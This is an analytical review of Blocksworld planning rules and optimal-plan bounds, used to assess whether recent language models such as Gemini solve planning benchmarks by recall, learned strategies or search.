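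GN2 follows the same rule but sends only deadlocked blocks to the table. It finds them by tracing what is in the way. Here, D needs A to be in place, A needs B to be in place, and B can't move because A is on it. The chain leads back to A, so GN2 moves A to the table. D can't go to its final position yet either, but moving it early wouldn't help, because no other block needs to go where D is. GN2 therefore always finds the four-move plan for this task, which is the shortest possible.

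Gupta and Nau blur this distinction when they write, in describing the rule, that every misplaced block with nothing on top is in a deadlock once no final move is available. D is a counterexample, since nothing in the goal tower has to go on E.

None of the three procedures compares two plans. Each can run in time proportional to the number of blocks, and programs from the mid-1990s handled ten thousand blocks in about a second. GN1 can run this fast by keeping one list of blocks that are ready for their final move and another of blocks that are stuck. A move changes the status of at most four blocks, so updating the lists takes a fixed amount of work per move.

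Unstack-Stack is also easy to carry out in writing. A solver can read the order for taking blocks down from the starting towers and the order for building from the goal. It doesn't have to track the current state, which is where a language model writing a long plan in one pass is most likely to make a mistake.

### How close the plans come to the optimum

Every misplaced block has to move at least once, and none of the three procedures moves a block more than twice. Their plans are therefore at most twice as long as the shortest plan. This limit holds for both moves and actions, since each move is two actions.

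Average results are much better than the worst case. Ambite and Knoblock, who used Unstack-Stack to produce initial plans for their rewriting planner, cite measurements by Slaney and Thiébaux. For tasks of the sizes Ambite and Knoblock were studying, Unstack-Stack's plans were about 1.22 times as long as the shortest.

The structure of random tasks helps explain this figure. According to Slaney and Thiébaux, most blocks in a random task start out of place, about 40% of blocks are deadlocked by themselves, and a task with 100 blocks typically has around 10 towers. Such a task needs roughly 100 moves plus 40 extra stops on the table, or at least 140 moves. Unstack-Stack needs at most about 90 moves to take the towers down and 90 to build the new ones. By this rough calculation, its plans are at most 1.3 times the optimal length. Blocks that are deadlocked by themselves have to move twice in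 any plan, so sending them to the table adds no extra moves.

A reader can run the procedures by hand on the four competition tasks in *Added IPC 2000 Blocks World example instances*. The table gives the number of actions in each plan.

| Task | Unstack-Stack | GN1 and GN2 | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOCKS-4-0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| BLOCKS-5-1 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| BLOCKS-8-1 | 22 | 20 | 20 |
| BLOCKS-9-2 | 30 | 26 | 26 |

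GN1 and GN2 find a shortest plan every time. Neither involves a real choice, because whenever no final move is available, only one block can be moved to the table. An optimal plan for a task like these is therefore not evidence of search. Unstack-Stack's four plans total 70 actions, 13% more than the minimum of 62.

On some tasks, a simple rule does produce longer plans than an optimal solver. Slaney and Thiébaux found that tasks are easy when they have many small towers or a few tall ones, and hardest in between, at around 14 towers for 100 blocks. They recommend testing planners on the hardest tasks and comparing plan length, because good programs solve Blocksworld so quickly that speed is not very informative.

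Although finding optimal plan lengths is NP-hard, Slaney and Thiébaux's optimal solver can handle about 150 blocks, according to their project page, *Blocks World*. The solver starts with the blocks that are deadlocked by themselves and finds the smallest set of blocks that breaks all the deadlocks found so far. It then runs GN1, allowing only the blocks in that set to stop on the table. If GN1 reaches the goal, the plan is optimal. If it gets stuck, the solver identifies a missed deadlock, adds it to the list and tries again.

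### What the bound means for the 102 tasks

Unstack-Stack also gives a ceiling on plan length that is slightly tighter than four actions per block. In a task with n blocks, at least one block is on the table at the start, so taking everything down needs at most n − 1 moves. At least one block is also on the table in the finished arrangement, so building needs at most n − 1 more. At two actions per move, the plan has at most

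2 × 2(n − 1) = 4(n − 1) actions.

For nine blocks, Unstack-Stack's plan has at most 32 actions. Its plan for BLOCKS-9-2 has 30 because that problem starts with two towers instead of one. If no block starts in place, the plan for n blocks has exactly 2(2n − s − g) actions, where s is the number of towers at the start and g is the number in the goal.

Applying the ceiling to the study by Göbel and colleagues requires the number of blocks in each task, which again has to come from the competition's numbering. That numbering has 30 tasks with 4 to 14 blocks and two tasks at each size from 15 to 50, for a total of 102. The matching total strongly suggests that the study used the same tasks, although it doesn't prove that they are in the same order.

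The next table covers the tasks that all four methods solved and assumes the competition's order. Where only some of a group's ten tasks qualify, the ceiling is a range that covers every possible selection of that many tasks.

| Tasks, by position | Blocks per task | Mean ceiling | Direct | Anytime LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 4–7 | 16.8 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 10–20 | 7–10 | 30.0 | 27.4 | 37.6 |
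| 20–30 | 10–14 | 43.6–45.3 | 40.4 | 36.2 |
| 30–40 | 15–19 | 60.0–68.0 | 59.7 | 63.3 |
| 40–50 | 20–24 | 81.1–86.9 | 78.0 | 92.6 |
| 50–60 | 25–29 | 98.0–110.0 | 99.5 | 144.5 |
| 70–80 | 35–39 | 137.3–150.7 | 139.3 | 136.7 |

The direct method beat anytime LAMA in four groups. In three of them, LAMA's average is above the ceiling, so a solver that took every tower apart and started again would also have beaten LAMA. In the fourth group, 30–40, the direct method leads by fewer than four actions and both averages are close to the ceiling.

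On the hardest tasks it solved, Anytime LAMA's plans are on average too long for the ceiling, whatever the order of the tasks. The competition's largest tasks have 50 blocks, for which the ceiling is 4 × (50 − 1) = 196 actions. The planner's plans averaged 374.7 actions in its last group of tasks and more than 196 in each of the three preceding groups.

Producing shorter plans than anytime LAMA is therefore weak evidence of recall. Beyond the first thirty tasks, the direct method's plans are about as long as Unstack-Stack's would be. On the first thirty, they were roughly 10 to 16% longer than optimal, compared with 13% for Unstack-Stack on the four public tasks, which are a small sample. A model reproducing memorised optimal plans would not have exceeded the optimum, but it could have memorised longer plans, such as another program's output, so the lengths don't rule out recall.

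The agentic method's most surprising success, a 186-action plan for task 101, fits the same pattern. Unstack-Stack would produce a plan of exactly that length if the task has 50 blocks and its start and goal have seven towers in total. The agentic plans in the 50–60 group fit less well. They average 124.5 actions, which is above the ceiling, so some of them must contain wasted moves.

An easy and more direct test would be to calculate the length of Unstack-Stack's plan for each task from the task file, compare it with the length of the model's plan, and check whether the model's plan finishes taking the towers down before it starts to build. If the plans consistently matched in length and order, the model would almost certainly be using this procedure. If the model's plans were regularly shorter, it would be using something closer to GN1 or GN2, or searching, or remembering better plans.

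### Whether language models can apply such rules

In 2024 there was good reason to doubt that language models could reliably carry out even Unstack-Stack. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave three models worked examples with the reasoning written out, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. One prompt demonstrated the whole procedure of taking every tower down and rebuilding. Another covered only the easier case in which all the blocks start on the table and the model just has to stack them into a single tower in the right order.

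They tested both prompts on 261 tasks of the easier kind, with towers of 3 to 20 blocks. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Full procedure | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Stacking only | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

With every prompt, accuracy dropped sharply as the towers grew taller than those in the examples. On the full range of Blocksworld tasks, the prompts stopped helping once a problem had more than a few blocks. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the models were matching surface patterns in the examples and had not learned the procedure.

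Their results are more mixed than this conclusion suggests. They write that only the most specific prompt came close to keeping the improvement, yet the full procedure gave GPT-4 most of the same gain and helped Claude 3 Opus more than the stacking prompt did. The decline with tower height is the stronger evidence, but errors that accumulate over a longer plan could also cause it.

Stechly and colleagues considered that explanation in a separate experiment on arithmetic. They tested five models on all 118 calculations that combine two single digits and give a single-digit result, and every model got all of them right. GPT-4-Turbo still failed on long expressions built from the same calculations. They took this as evidence that the model's problem was learning the procedure, not executing its steps. But simplifying a long expression also requires finding the next bracket to simplify and copying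 the rest correctly, and the isolated calculations don't test either skill.

These results apply to models from early 2024 and to a procedure taught in the prompt, whereas a learned strategy would come from training. In the study by Göbel and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 had no worked examples, yet it solved half of the tasks in the 80–90 group with the direct method. By the competition's numbering, those tasks have 40 to 44 blocks, so a plan needs at least 80 actions or so if nearly every block starts out of place. Because the tasks are public, this success can't show whether the model used a rule or its memory, but it does show that even a small model can now write very long plans without an error. Bohnet and colleagues reproduce a published summary of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, which describes taking a tower down layer by layer.

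Another way to find out whether a model has a general strategy is to ask it to write a program that takes any task in the domain and returns a plan. An ordinary computer runs the program and keeps track of the blocks, so the model can't make slips partway through a long plan. The program also has to work on tasks the model didn't see when it wrote the code, so a memorised plan for one task doesn't help.

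Several systems from 2025 and 2026 use language models in this way. One, GenePlan, has a model write planning programs for whole domains. Its programs averaged 0.91 for plan quality, compared with 0.93 for leading classical planners and 0.64 for a language model prompted to reason step by step. Because an unsolved task scores zero, the programs must have solved at least 91% of their tasks. If they solved all of them, their plans were about 10% longer on average than the best known. The lower score for step-by-step prompting could reflect failed tasks, longer plans or both.

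Other researchers have models write only a planner's heuristic. The model writes candidate heuristics in code, the system tests each on a set of training tasks, and a conventional search then uses the best one. This requires less of the model because the search still finds the plan.

GenePlan's score shows that a model can write a general strategy as a program that produces short plans for new tasks. The model may have learned that strategy in training, but that would be different from recalling plans for particular tasks. A program can also contain a search, so one would have to read the code to know whether a simple rule was enough. A model that can write a good program may still use a different method when asked for a plan directly. Running the program on the same tasks and comparing its plans with the model's, action by action, would show whether they agree.

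## Optimal plans as Blocksworld tasks grow

The competition tasks are public, so results on them cannot show whether a model applies a rule or remembers a plan. In April 2026, Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results on Blocksworld tasks they had generated, some with thousands of blocks. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model that reasons at length before it answers, returned plans of optimal length for many of these tasks, the longest with 788 actions. LAMA found no plan for most of those tasks within its time limit. Bohnet and colleagues concluded that the model reasons about the structure of the task.

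Recall of specific training examples does not plausibly explain plans this long on new tasks with randomly numbered blocks. The remaining explanations are a learned strategy and search at answer time. Which is more likely depends on how hard it is to find an optimal plan for these particular tasks.

### How the tasks scale

Each task starts with a set of towers. The goal is to stack a few of the blocks, called targets here, on one another in a given order. The other blocks can end up anywhere. In the three main series, no starting tower contains more than one target.

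The first series, Grand Challenge, increases everything at once, from 6 towers and 2 targets to 98 towers and 21 targets. Harvest has 4 to 207 towers, each 5 to 8 blocks high with one target. High Towers has 12 towers and one target, and the towers grow from about 10 blocks to almost 1,000.

The prompt contains the domain file, one solved example with four blocks, and the task. It lists the facts about the starting arrangement in random order, so the model has to work out how each tower is stacked from statements such as "b34 is on b3".

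With one target per tower, the optimal plan length follows from a formula. If S is the number of targets and dᵢ is the number of blocks on top of target i, the optimal length is

2(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_S) + 2(S − 1).

Every block on top of a target has to move at least once, and each move takes two actions. Every target except the bottom one also has to move once, which gives the second term.

The smallest Grand Challenge task has 50 blocks in six towers, and the goal is to put b3 on b16. Seven blocks sit on top of b3 and three on top of b16, so the optimal length is 2 × (7 + 3) + 2 × (2 − 1) = 22 actions. Gemini's plan also had 22 actions. Unstack-Stack, which first takes all six towers apart, would have needed 90.

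High Towers departs slightly from the formula. All its optimal lengths are odd, so each optimal plan ends with a block still in the hand. This would happen if the goal were only to uncover the target or pick it up.

### Results in the three main series

Bohnet and colleagues compared Gemini with the 2011 version of LAMA and with A*, which guarantees an optimal plan if it finishes. Both planners had 60 seconds of search per task. The table gives the number of tasks solved in each series.

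| Series | Tasks | Gemini, valid plans | Gemini, optimal plans | LAMA, valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| Harvest | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| High Towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |

Gemini solved the first 15 Grand Challenge tasks. It failed the next one, whose optimal plan has 502 actions, solved the one after that with 536 actions, and failed all the rest. In High Towers, its longest valid plan had 619 actions. That task has around 3,700 blocks, but only about 310 matter, and the model had to pick them out of the shuffled list.

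LAMA's plans were often longer even where it succeeded. With 14 Harvest towers, LAMA used 94 actions and Gemini used the optimal 70. With 24 towers, LAMA used 284 and Gemini used 188. In Grand Challenge, however, LAMA matched the optimum on six tasks and used 116 actions instead of 108 on the seventh.

The paper describes Gemini's performance as switching from perfect optimality to complete failure. This is true of Grand Challenge and High Towers, but in Harvest five of the 14 valid plans were longer than necessary. One, for 34 towers, used 456 actions when 268 would have been enough.

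In the paper's detailed results for High Towers, ten of the 20 failures on the Blocksworld version were invalid plans with exactly the optimal number of actions. The same is true of five of the 17 Grand Challenge failures. A plan of the right length that fails validation probably has the right overall structure and an error somewhere, such as a wrong block name.

The two planners' failures are weaker evidence of difficulty than they appear. According to the text, A* failed on every High Towers task, but the table shows that it solved the first with a five-action plan. Its other failures don't mean that these tasks are hard to solve optimally, since the formula gives the answer immediately. A* doesn't have the formula and has to prove that no shorter plan exists.

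LAMA's limit seems to depend more on the number of blocks than on the difficulty of the plan. In Grand Challenge, it succeeded with about 380 blocks and failed with about 455. In High Towers, it succeeded with about 370 and failed with about 600, even though the task it failed has a plan of only 69 actions. A Blocksworld task with n blocks has 2n² possible actions, or about 720,000 for 600 blocks, and LAMA has to process these repeatedly when computing its heuristics. In Harvest, however, LAMA's limit was below 200 blocks, so the number of targets must also matter.

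LAMA does considerably better with more time. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave it 30 minutes per task. It solved 28 of 45 Blocksworld tasks, which had between 5 and 477 blocks, with plans of up to 1,194 actions. Those tasks differ from those in the 2026 study, but 60 seconds is clearly a short limit for tasks of this size.

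### A fixed rule that is already optimal

The formula for the optimal length also describes how to reach it. A solver removes whatever is on top of each target, puts those blocks on the table, and then stacks the targets in the required order. No block moves twice, so the plan always has the optimal length. The solver never has to compare plans. It also doesn't have to choose a route when it looks for the blocks in the way, because each block has at most one other block on it.

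A simple program can learn such a rule from very little data. Bonet, Francès and Geffner (2018), in *Learning Features and Abstract Actions for Computing Generalized Plans*, gave their program three small Blocksworld tasks in which the goal was to put a block x on a block y in another tower. From 420 sampled moves, the program selected five features, including the number of blocks above x and the number above y. A planner then turned these into a rule that works for any number of blocks: clear x, clear y, pick up x and put it on y. On the smallest Grand Challenge task, the rule produces a 22-action plan, the same length as Gemini's.

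Optimal plans in the main series are therefore weak evidence about search. They do show that Gemini can follow long chains through a shuffled list and write hundreds of actions without a mistake, which the models of early 2024 could not do even with the procedure in the prompt. Plan length may not be the hardest part. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) found that difficulty for language models did not follow plan length, and that long plans repeating a simple pattern were among the easiest. High Towers plans are almost entirely repetitive, unstacking one block after another and putting each one down.

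### The same tasks as graph operations

Bohnet and colleagues suspected that Gemini was using prior knowledge of Blocksworld, because its reasoning referred to stacks of blocks from the start, although the prompt contained only unordered facts. So they rewrote every task as a puzzle about a graph, a network of nodes joined by arrows.

In the rewritten version, each block becomes a numbered node, and an arrow from one node to another means the second block sits on the first. The table becomes a root node that can have any number of outgoing arrows, and the hand becomes a "transfer node" that can have only one. A clear block becomes a leaf, a node with no outgoing arrows. The four Blocksworld actions become operations that detach a leaf from a node or the root and attach it to another leaf or the root. Every valid plan in one version corresponds to a valid plan of the same length in the other.

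| Series | Tasks | Blocksworld: valid (optimal) | Graph: valid (optimal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge | 33 | 16 (16) | 14 (14) |
| Harvest | 43 | 14 (9) | 13 (5) |
| High Towers | 48 | 13 (13) | 14 (14) |

The graph figures for Harvest come from the paper's text, which gives one more valid plan and two more optimal ones than the paper's table. The table lists 12 valid plans, three of them optimal. It leaves out some tasks, but those omissions can't explain the difference, because one more valid plan could add at most one optimal plan.

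Overall, Gemini did almost as well on the graphs. Bohnet and colleagues argue that the rewritten task has no blocks or gravity, so the model can't rely on memorised stacking habits, and that its success indicates "genuine topological reasoning". The result is good evidence that the model doesn't need Blocksworld's vocabulary. It also makes instance recall even less plausible, because the training data are unlikely to contain plans written in these invented operations.

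A learned strategy could still work on the rewritten task. The graph prompt calls the network a "hierarchical data structure", explains the one-place buffer, and includes the same four-block example as the Blocksworld prompt, translated into graph operations. Clearing a block is equivalent to removing leaves to reach a node further in, which is a familiar procedure in programming. The model might also recognise the graph task as Blocksworld. Corrêa and colleagues found that a later version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, consistently recognised Blocksworld from its structure when random strings replaced all the names. In the 2026 appendix, an answer to a graph task calls the nodes b2 and b49, although the prompt calls them n2 and n49. This may be an editing slip, but a model could also produce these names if it had translated the graph back into blocks.

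The lengths of the graph plans suggest a fixed procedure. In the Harvest table, nine valid graph plans are longer than optimal, and seven of these exceed the optimum by exactly two actions, whether the optimum is 36 or 766. Moving the bottom target to the root before building on it, when it could have stayed where it was, would add exactly two actions at any size. A model that was comparing plans would have had many chances to avoid the extra actions. Inspecting the plans would show whether they contain this unnecessary move.

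Gemini often solved a task in one version and failed it in the other. In Grand Challenge, it solved eight tasks in both versions, eight only as Blocksworld and six only as graphs. It failed the easiest graph task, with an optimal length of 22, but solved the hardest, with an optimal length of 1,284. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that Gemini may use partly separate ways of reasoning for the two versions. Occasional slips are a simpler explanation, especially since 12 of the 19 failed graph plans in this series had exactly the optimal length. Running each task several times would show whether the differences between versions are stable.

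### What the reasoning tokens show

Bohnet and colleagues consider two explanations for Gemini's success. The model may work through the task step by step in its reasoning text, which stores its intermediate results. Or it may have a kind of internal map of the towers, in which blocks from the same tower lie close together, so it can find the relevant chain without tracing each link.

They favour the first explanation, partly because of how much Gemini reasoned. In all three series, its successful plans used about 47 reasoning tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) for each action in the optimal plan. A 100-action plan took around 4,700 tokens and a 500-action plan around 23,500. They take the tendency of failed attempts to use more tokens as a sign that the model had reached a fixed limit.

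The published reasoning for the smallest Grand Challenge task also describes a step-by-step procedure. The model starts from b3 and works upward one block at a time until it has listed all seven. It does the same for b16, sets out a four-part plan (clear b3, clear b16, pick up b3, put it on b16), and then writes the actions and checks them. The published text doesn't show the model comparing plans, but it could have left out rejected alternatives. Google says in its developer documentation that users see only summaries of the model's reasoning, while the token count covers the full text.

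The steady token count suggests that the model did not explore many alternative plans. Doing so would probably take more tokens per action as the tasks grew, because the number of alternatives rises steeply. Forty-seven tokens per action are enough to look up a block, write the action and check it, but leave little room for considering alternatives. The procedure that Bohnet and colleagues sometimes call a search looks for blocks in a list and considers only one plan.

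Linear growth is also common in tasks that require almost no decisions. *SokoBench* (2026) tested reasoning models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked squares, using simple corridors of different lengths. For correct solutions, the number of reasoning tokens grew almost linearly with corridor length. Another explanation for long failed attempts, according to the study, is that models got stuck repeating the same action or thought until they ran out of tokens.

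A fixed limit on plan length doesn't fit the graph results well. Gemini's Blocksworld plans failed from 540 actions onwards in Grand Challenge and from 665 in High Towers, but it solved graph tasks with plans of 905, 989 and 1,284 actions. A limit on reasoning tokens should also cause failures only at greater lengths than those in Blocksworld. Corrêa and colleagues report a maximum of 65,536 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At 47 tokens per action, a model with the same maximum would have enough for almost 1,400 actions.

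The idea of an internal map has less support. It comes from *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025), which studied "path-star" graphs, where several separate paths lead out from a central node. Blocksworld towers have this shape, with the table at the centre. The researchers trained models on the individual links of one large graph and on some of its complete paths. The models could then find the first step of paths they had never seen in full, in graphs with up to 50,000 nodes. The models also represented nodes on the same path similarly, even when trained only on the links.

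Those models had stored the graph in their weights during training. Gemini gets a new arrangement in every prompt, and according to Noroozizadeh and colleagues, this kind of model fails even on tiny graphs when the graph is in the prompt. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) explains why. During training, the model is always given the correct path so far, so it can predict most steps by copying the only link that leads onwards. Only the first step requires working back from the end of the path, and the model gets too little guidance to learn it.

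Gemini is far larger and can write out its reasoning before it answers, so this failure doesn't directly apply to it. But Bohnet and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for a map comes from a different setting, and they leave the question open because answering it would require access to the model's internal activity.

### Two targets in the same tower

A fourth series, Interleaved Harvest, better tests whether a solver is following a rule or searching. Each starting tower now contains two target blocks, one deeper than the other, and the goal is to stack all the targets in a single tower. The required order forces the solver to alternate between the starting towers. With N starting towers, the optimal plan length is twice the total number of blocks above the deeper targets, plus 2N.

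This formula works only if the shallower targets belong at the bottom of the new tower. An optimal solver can then move each shallower target straight to its final position as soon as it is free. A solver that first puts every block on the table has to pick up nearly all of the shallower targets again.

According to the appendix, Gemini found valid plans for 18 of the 50 tasks (36%). The main text gives a success rate of 58%, and the paper does not explain the difference. Only five of the 18 plans were optimal. The table shows the number of actions for some of the tasks. Its last column, which is not from the paper, gives an estimate of the number of actions needed to dismantle every tower and then build the new one.

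| Towers | Optimal | LAMA | Gemini | Dismantle, then build (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 88 |
| 8 | 84 | 84 | 110 | 118 |
| 10 | 106 | 106 | 132 | 148 |
| 12 | 152 | 260 | 182 | 178 |
| 16 | 190 | 326 | 236 | 238 |
| 20 | 238 | 614 | 302 | 298 |
| 28 | 308 | none | 308 | 418 |
| 38 | 440 | none | 586 | 568 |
| 72 | 788 | none | 788 | 1,078 |
| 78 | 860 | none | 1,122 | 1,168 |

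LAMA's and Gemini's plans were equally efficient with up to 6 towers. With 8 and 10 towers, LAMA found optimal plans while Gemini's were 26 actions too long. From 12 towers onwards, LAMA's plans were much less efficient than Gemini's, so the paper's claim that they were consistently less efficient holds only for these larger tasks.

The estimate assumes that towers of 5, 6, 7 and 8 blocks are equally common, so the average height is 6.5. Dismantling N towers then takes about 11N actions, and stacking 2N targets takes 4N − 2, for a total of about 15N − 2. Gemini's 13 valid but non-optimal plans have 4,888 actions in total, compared with an estimate of 4,924 and an optimum of 3,742 for the same tasks. No plan differs from its estimate by more than 11%.

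This close match suggests that Gemini usually took the towers apart and then built the new one. Corrêa and colleagues saw the same approach in the reasoning of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often unstacked all the blocks in a Blocksworld task before it started to build. The action sequences would be needed to confirm which blocks Gemini moved, because a solver that stopped dismantling just below each deeper target would produce only slightly shorter plans.

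The five optimal plans, including those for 28 and 72 towers, show that the model can do better, but they don't require search either. A solver can always get an optimal plan by building the new tower from the bottom up, each time uncovering the next target and moving it straight into place. Gemini seems to have used this rule on some tasks and the cruder one on others. A limited search could explain why plans were optimal for up to six towers and longer than necessary after that, but it would be surprising if such a search failed to find an optimal plan with 8 towers and found one with 72.

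The interleaved series is therefore better explained by a learned strategy, or more than one, than by search at answer time. Bohnet and colleagues come close to accepting this possibility in a footnote that distinguishes simulation, where the model tracks what is true after each action, from scripting, where it produces a fixed sequence such as "unstack all". They think Gemini is closer to simulation because it detects when a covered block becomes free, but add that they "cannot rule out just repetitive pattern application". The two can also occur together, since a solver has to track the blocks to apply even a simple rule.

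Gupta and Nau traced the difficulty of optimal Blocksworld planning to deadlocks, which force some blocks to move twice. None of the four series has this difficulty, because their optimal plans never move a block twice. Bohnet and colleagues leave more general goals to future work. New tasks with many overlapping deadlocks would be a stronger test. The solver by Slaney and Thiébaux could supply the optimal plan lengths, and GN1 and GN2 would show how close a simple rule gets to them. If a model's plans were regularly shorter than those from GN1 and GN2, that would be evidence of search.

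## Fresh tasks and renamed tasks

Bohnet and colleagues protected their test against recall by generating new tasks and rewriting them as graphs, which removed the familiar words. Other researchers use simpler versions of both methods. They test models on fresh tasks, which are newly generated from a known domain, or on renamed tasks, which keep their rules and objects but give everything a new name.

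### What each test removes

A model can't reproduce a plan for a fresh task, such as a new arrangement of 100 blocks, if nobody has ever written one. Using fresh tasks guards less well against memorisation when the tasks are small, because there are few of them. Five blocks can be arranged on a table in 501 ways, which gives about 250,000 combinations of start and goal, but only about 2,100 if the blocks' names are ignored. A newly generated five-block task may therefore match one in the training data except for the blocks' names.

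Renaming removes the meaning of the words. A reader of "pick up" can guess that the hand must be empty before the action and full after it. If the action is called "attack", the reader has to find this in the rules and remember it. Renaming also prevents a model from matching the task to memorised text, unless the model translates the new names back. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, which uses names only as labels.

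Neither fresh tasks nor renamed tasks remove the domain's structure. Renamed Blocksworld still has four actions, and two of them still undo the other two. A model that has learned a strategy for Blocksworld can use it on a fresh task, and also on a renamed one if it detects the resemblance. A test that also removes the structure needs a domain with new rules.

### GPT-4 and Mystery Blocksworld

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known early results in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. They took the idea of renaming tasks from the 1998 International Planning Competition, where Drew McDermott used renamed domains to check that planners didn't depend on knowing the domain. They generated 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks and made two renamed versions, called Mystery Blocksworld. One uses misleading names, such as "attack" for picking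 up a block, "feast" for unstacking one and "planet" for being on the table. The other uses random letters and digits. PlanBench, a companion benchmark from the same group, has since become a common test of planning in language models.

The table gives the share of tasks GPT-4 solved, calculated from the published counts. Some combinations have no published result.

| Prompt | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
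|---|---|---|---|
| English, one example | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| English, no example | 35.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| English, example with reasoning | 35.7% | 9.0% | – |
| PDDL, one example | 12.5% | 2.8% | – |
| PDDL, no example | 17.7% | 0.5% | – |

Valmeekam and colleagues argued that a model that reasons should do equally well when the names in a task are changed. GPT-4 did worse on the renamed tasks, so they concluded that its success on the ordinary ones was probably due to pattern matching.

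These figures don't point to recall of particular plans, which is only one of the things pattern matching could mean. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary tasks in English but far fewer in PDDL, the language in which the competition publishes its tasks. A model that remembered published plans should have done at least as well in PDDL. GPT-4 seems to have had trouble working from a formal description, and meaningless names would make that harder. Adding an example with written-out reasoning hardly changed the result on ordinary tasks but raised the number solved with misleading names from 26 to 54, which suggests that some failures came from losing track of the rules.

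Error messages helped GPT-4 much less when the tasks used misleading names. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 up to 15 rounds of error messages from a validator on 50 ordinary tasks it had failed. It eventually solved 41 of them, but only 5 of 50 tasks with misleading names.

The same study gave 50 people one ordinary Blocksworld task each and let them take as many actions as they liked. Thirty-five gave an optimal plan, 11 failed, and only four gave a valid plan that was longer than necessary. On these small tasks, people showed the same jump from short plans to failure that Göbel and colleagues took as a sign of recall, though the participants had presumably not memorised the solutions.

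Later models did much better on renamed tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview solved about half of them in 2024. According to Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' summary of the research, such reasoning models improved markedly but were still unreliable on larger and renamed tasks.

### Eight domains, with and without their names

Corrêa and colleagues used much harder tasks. They generated 360 fresh tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, using the competition's size ranges. Their Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, while PlanBench's have at most five and need at most 16 actions. The other domains involve making sandwiches for children with allergies (Childsnack), painting floor tiles (Floortile), running a lift (Miconic), steering planetary rovers (Rovers), pushing boxes (Sokoban), collecting spanners to tighten nuts (Spanner) and delivering packages (Transport).

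Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. The prompt contained the domain and task files, worked examples from two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. In the renamed version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, objects and predicates, which are the properties and relations that the rules refer to, such as one block being on another. The planners had 30 minutes per task on a single processor core. The strongest planner was Scorpion Maidu, which won the competition's satisficing track in 2023.

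The table gives the number of tasks solved, with ordinary names first and random names second. The planner's results are the same for both.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 / 31 | 21 / 12 | 19 / 3 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 44 / 40 | 38 / 33 | 33 / 28 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 / 18 | 10 / 3 | 5 / 0 |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 / 35 | 35 / 28 | 27 / 14 |
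| Rovers | 31 | 16 / 15 | 14 / 10 | 9 / 5 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 / 14 | 15 / 7 | 10 / 0 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 / 44 | 45 / 38 | 38 / 34 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 / 34 | 27 / 21 | 16 / 9 |
| Total of 360 | 234 | 245 / 231 | 205 / 152 | 157 / 93 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 6% fewer tasks when they were renamed, GPT-5 26% fewer and DeepSeek-R1 41% fewer. GPT-4.1 solved 20 ordinary tasks and no renamed ones, and GPT-3.5 solved none of either kind.

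Recall of specific instances can't explain Gemini's 245 solved tasks, because almost all of them are too large to have appeared in the training data by chance, but a set of learned strategies might explain them. Gemini's lead over the planner Scorpion Maidu comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where, as Corrêa and colleagues point out, plans repeat the same pattern of actions. Without those two domains, Scorpion Maidu leads by 181 tasks to 156. Its lead is large in Rovers and Miconic and smaller in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a careless push can make the goal unreachable. These results are roughly what one would expect of a solver that is better at applying a routine than at searching, although task size also differs between domains.

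These figures are counts of solved tasks. Corrêa and colleagues don't compare the lengths of the models' and planners' plans task by task, so we can't tell from their study whether Gemini's plans are unusually short. But GPT-5's plan for one fresh Miconic task had 1,729 actions. The planner LAMA solved all 45 Miconic tasks with plans of at most 1,438 actions, so GPT-5's plan was at least 291 actions longer than LAMA's for the same task. GPT-5 may have been following a rule such as fetching passengers one at a time, which takes up to four actions per passenger, or up to 1,880 for the largest task.

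### When a model sees through the new names

Replacing names with random strings did not always hide the domain from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Corrêa and colleagues found from its published reasoning that it consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport by their structure. For example, it recognised a grid with objects to push as Sokoban. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

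If recognising a domain kept Gemini's score up, the score should fall less in the four domains it recognised. The next table totals the results for those four domains and for the others, with 180 tasks in each set.

| Model | Recognised by Gemini | Not recognised by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 / 97 (−7%) | 141 / 134 (−5%) |
| GPT-5 | 73 / 43 (−41%) | 132 / 109 (−17%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 / 12 (−76%) | 107 / 81 (−24%) |

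Gemini lost seven tasks net in each set. Corrêa and colleagues conclude from the small losses in the unrecognised domains that Gemini's ability "is not reducible to domain recall". This conclusion is fair, since Gemini solved 134 renamed tasks without any sign that it recognised their domain.

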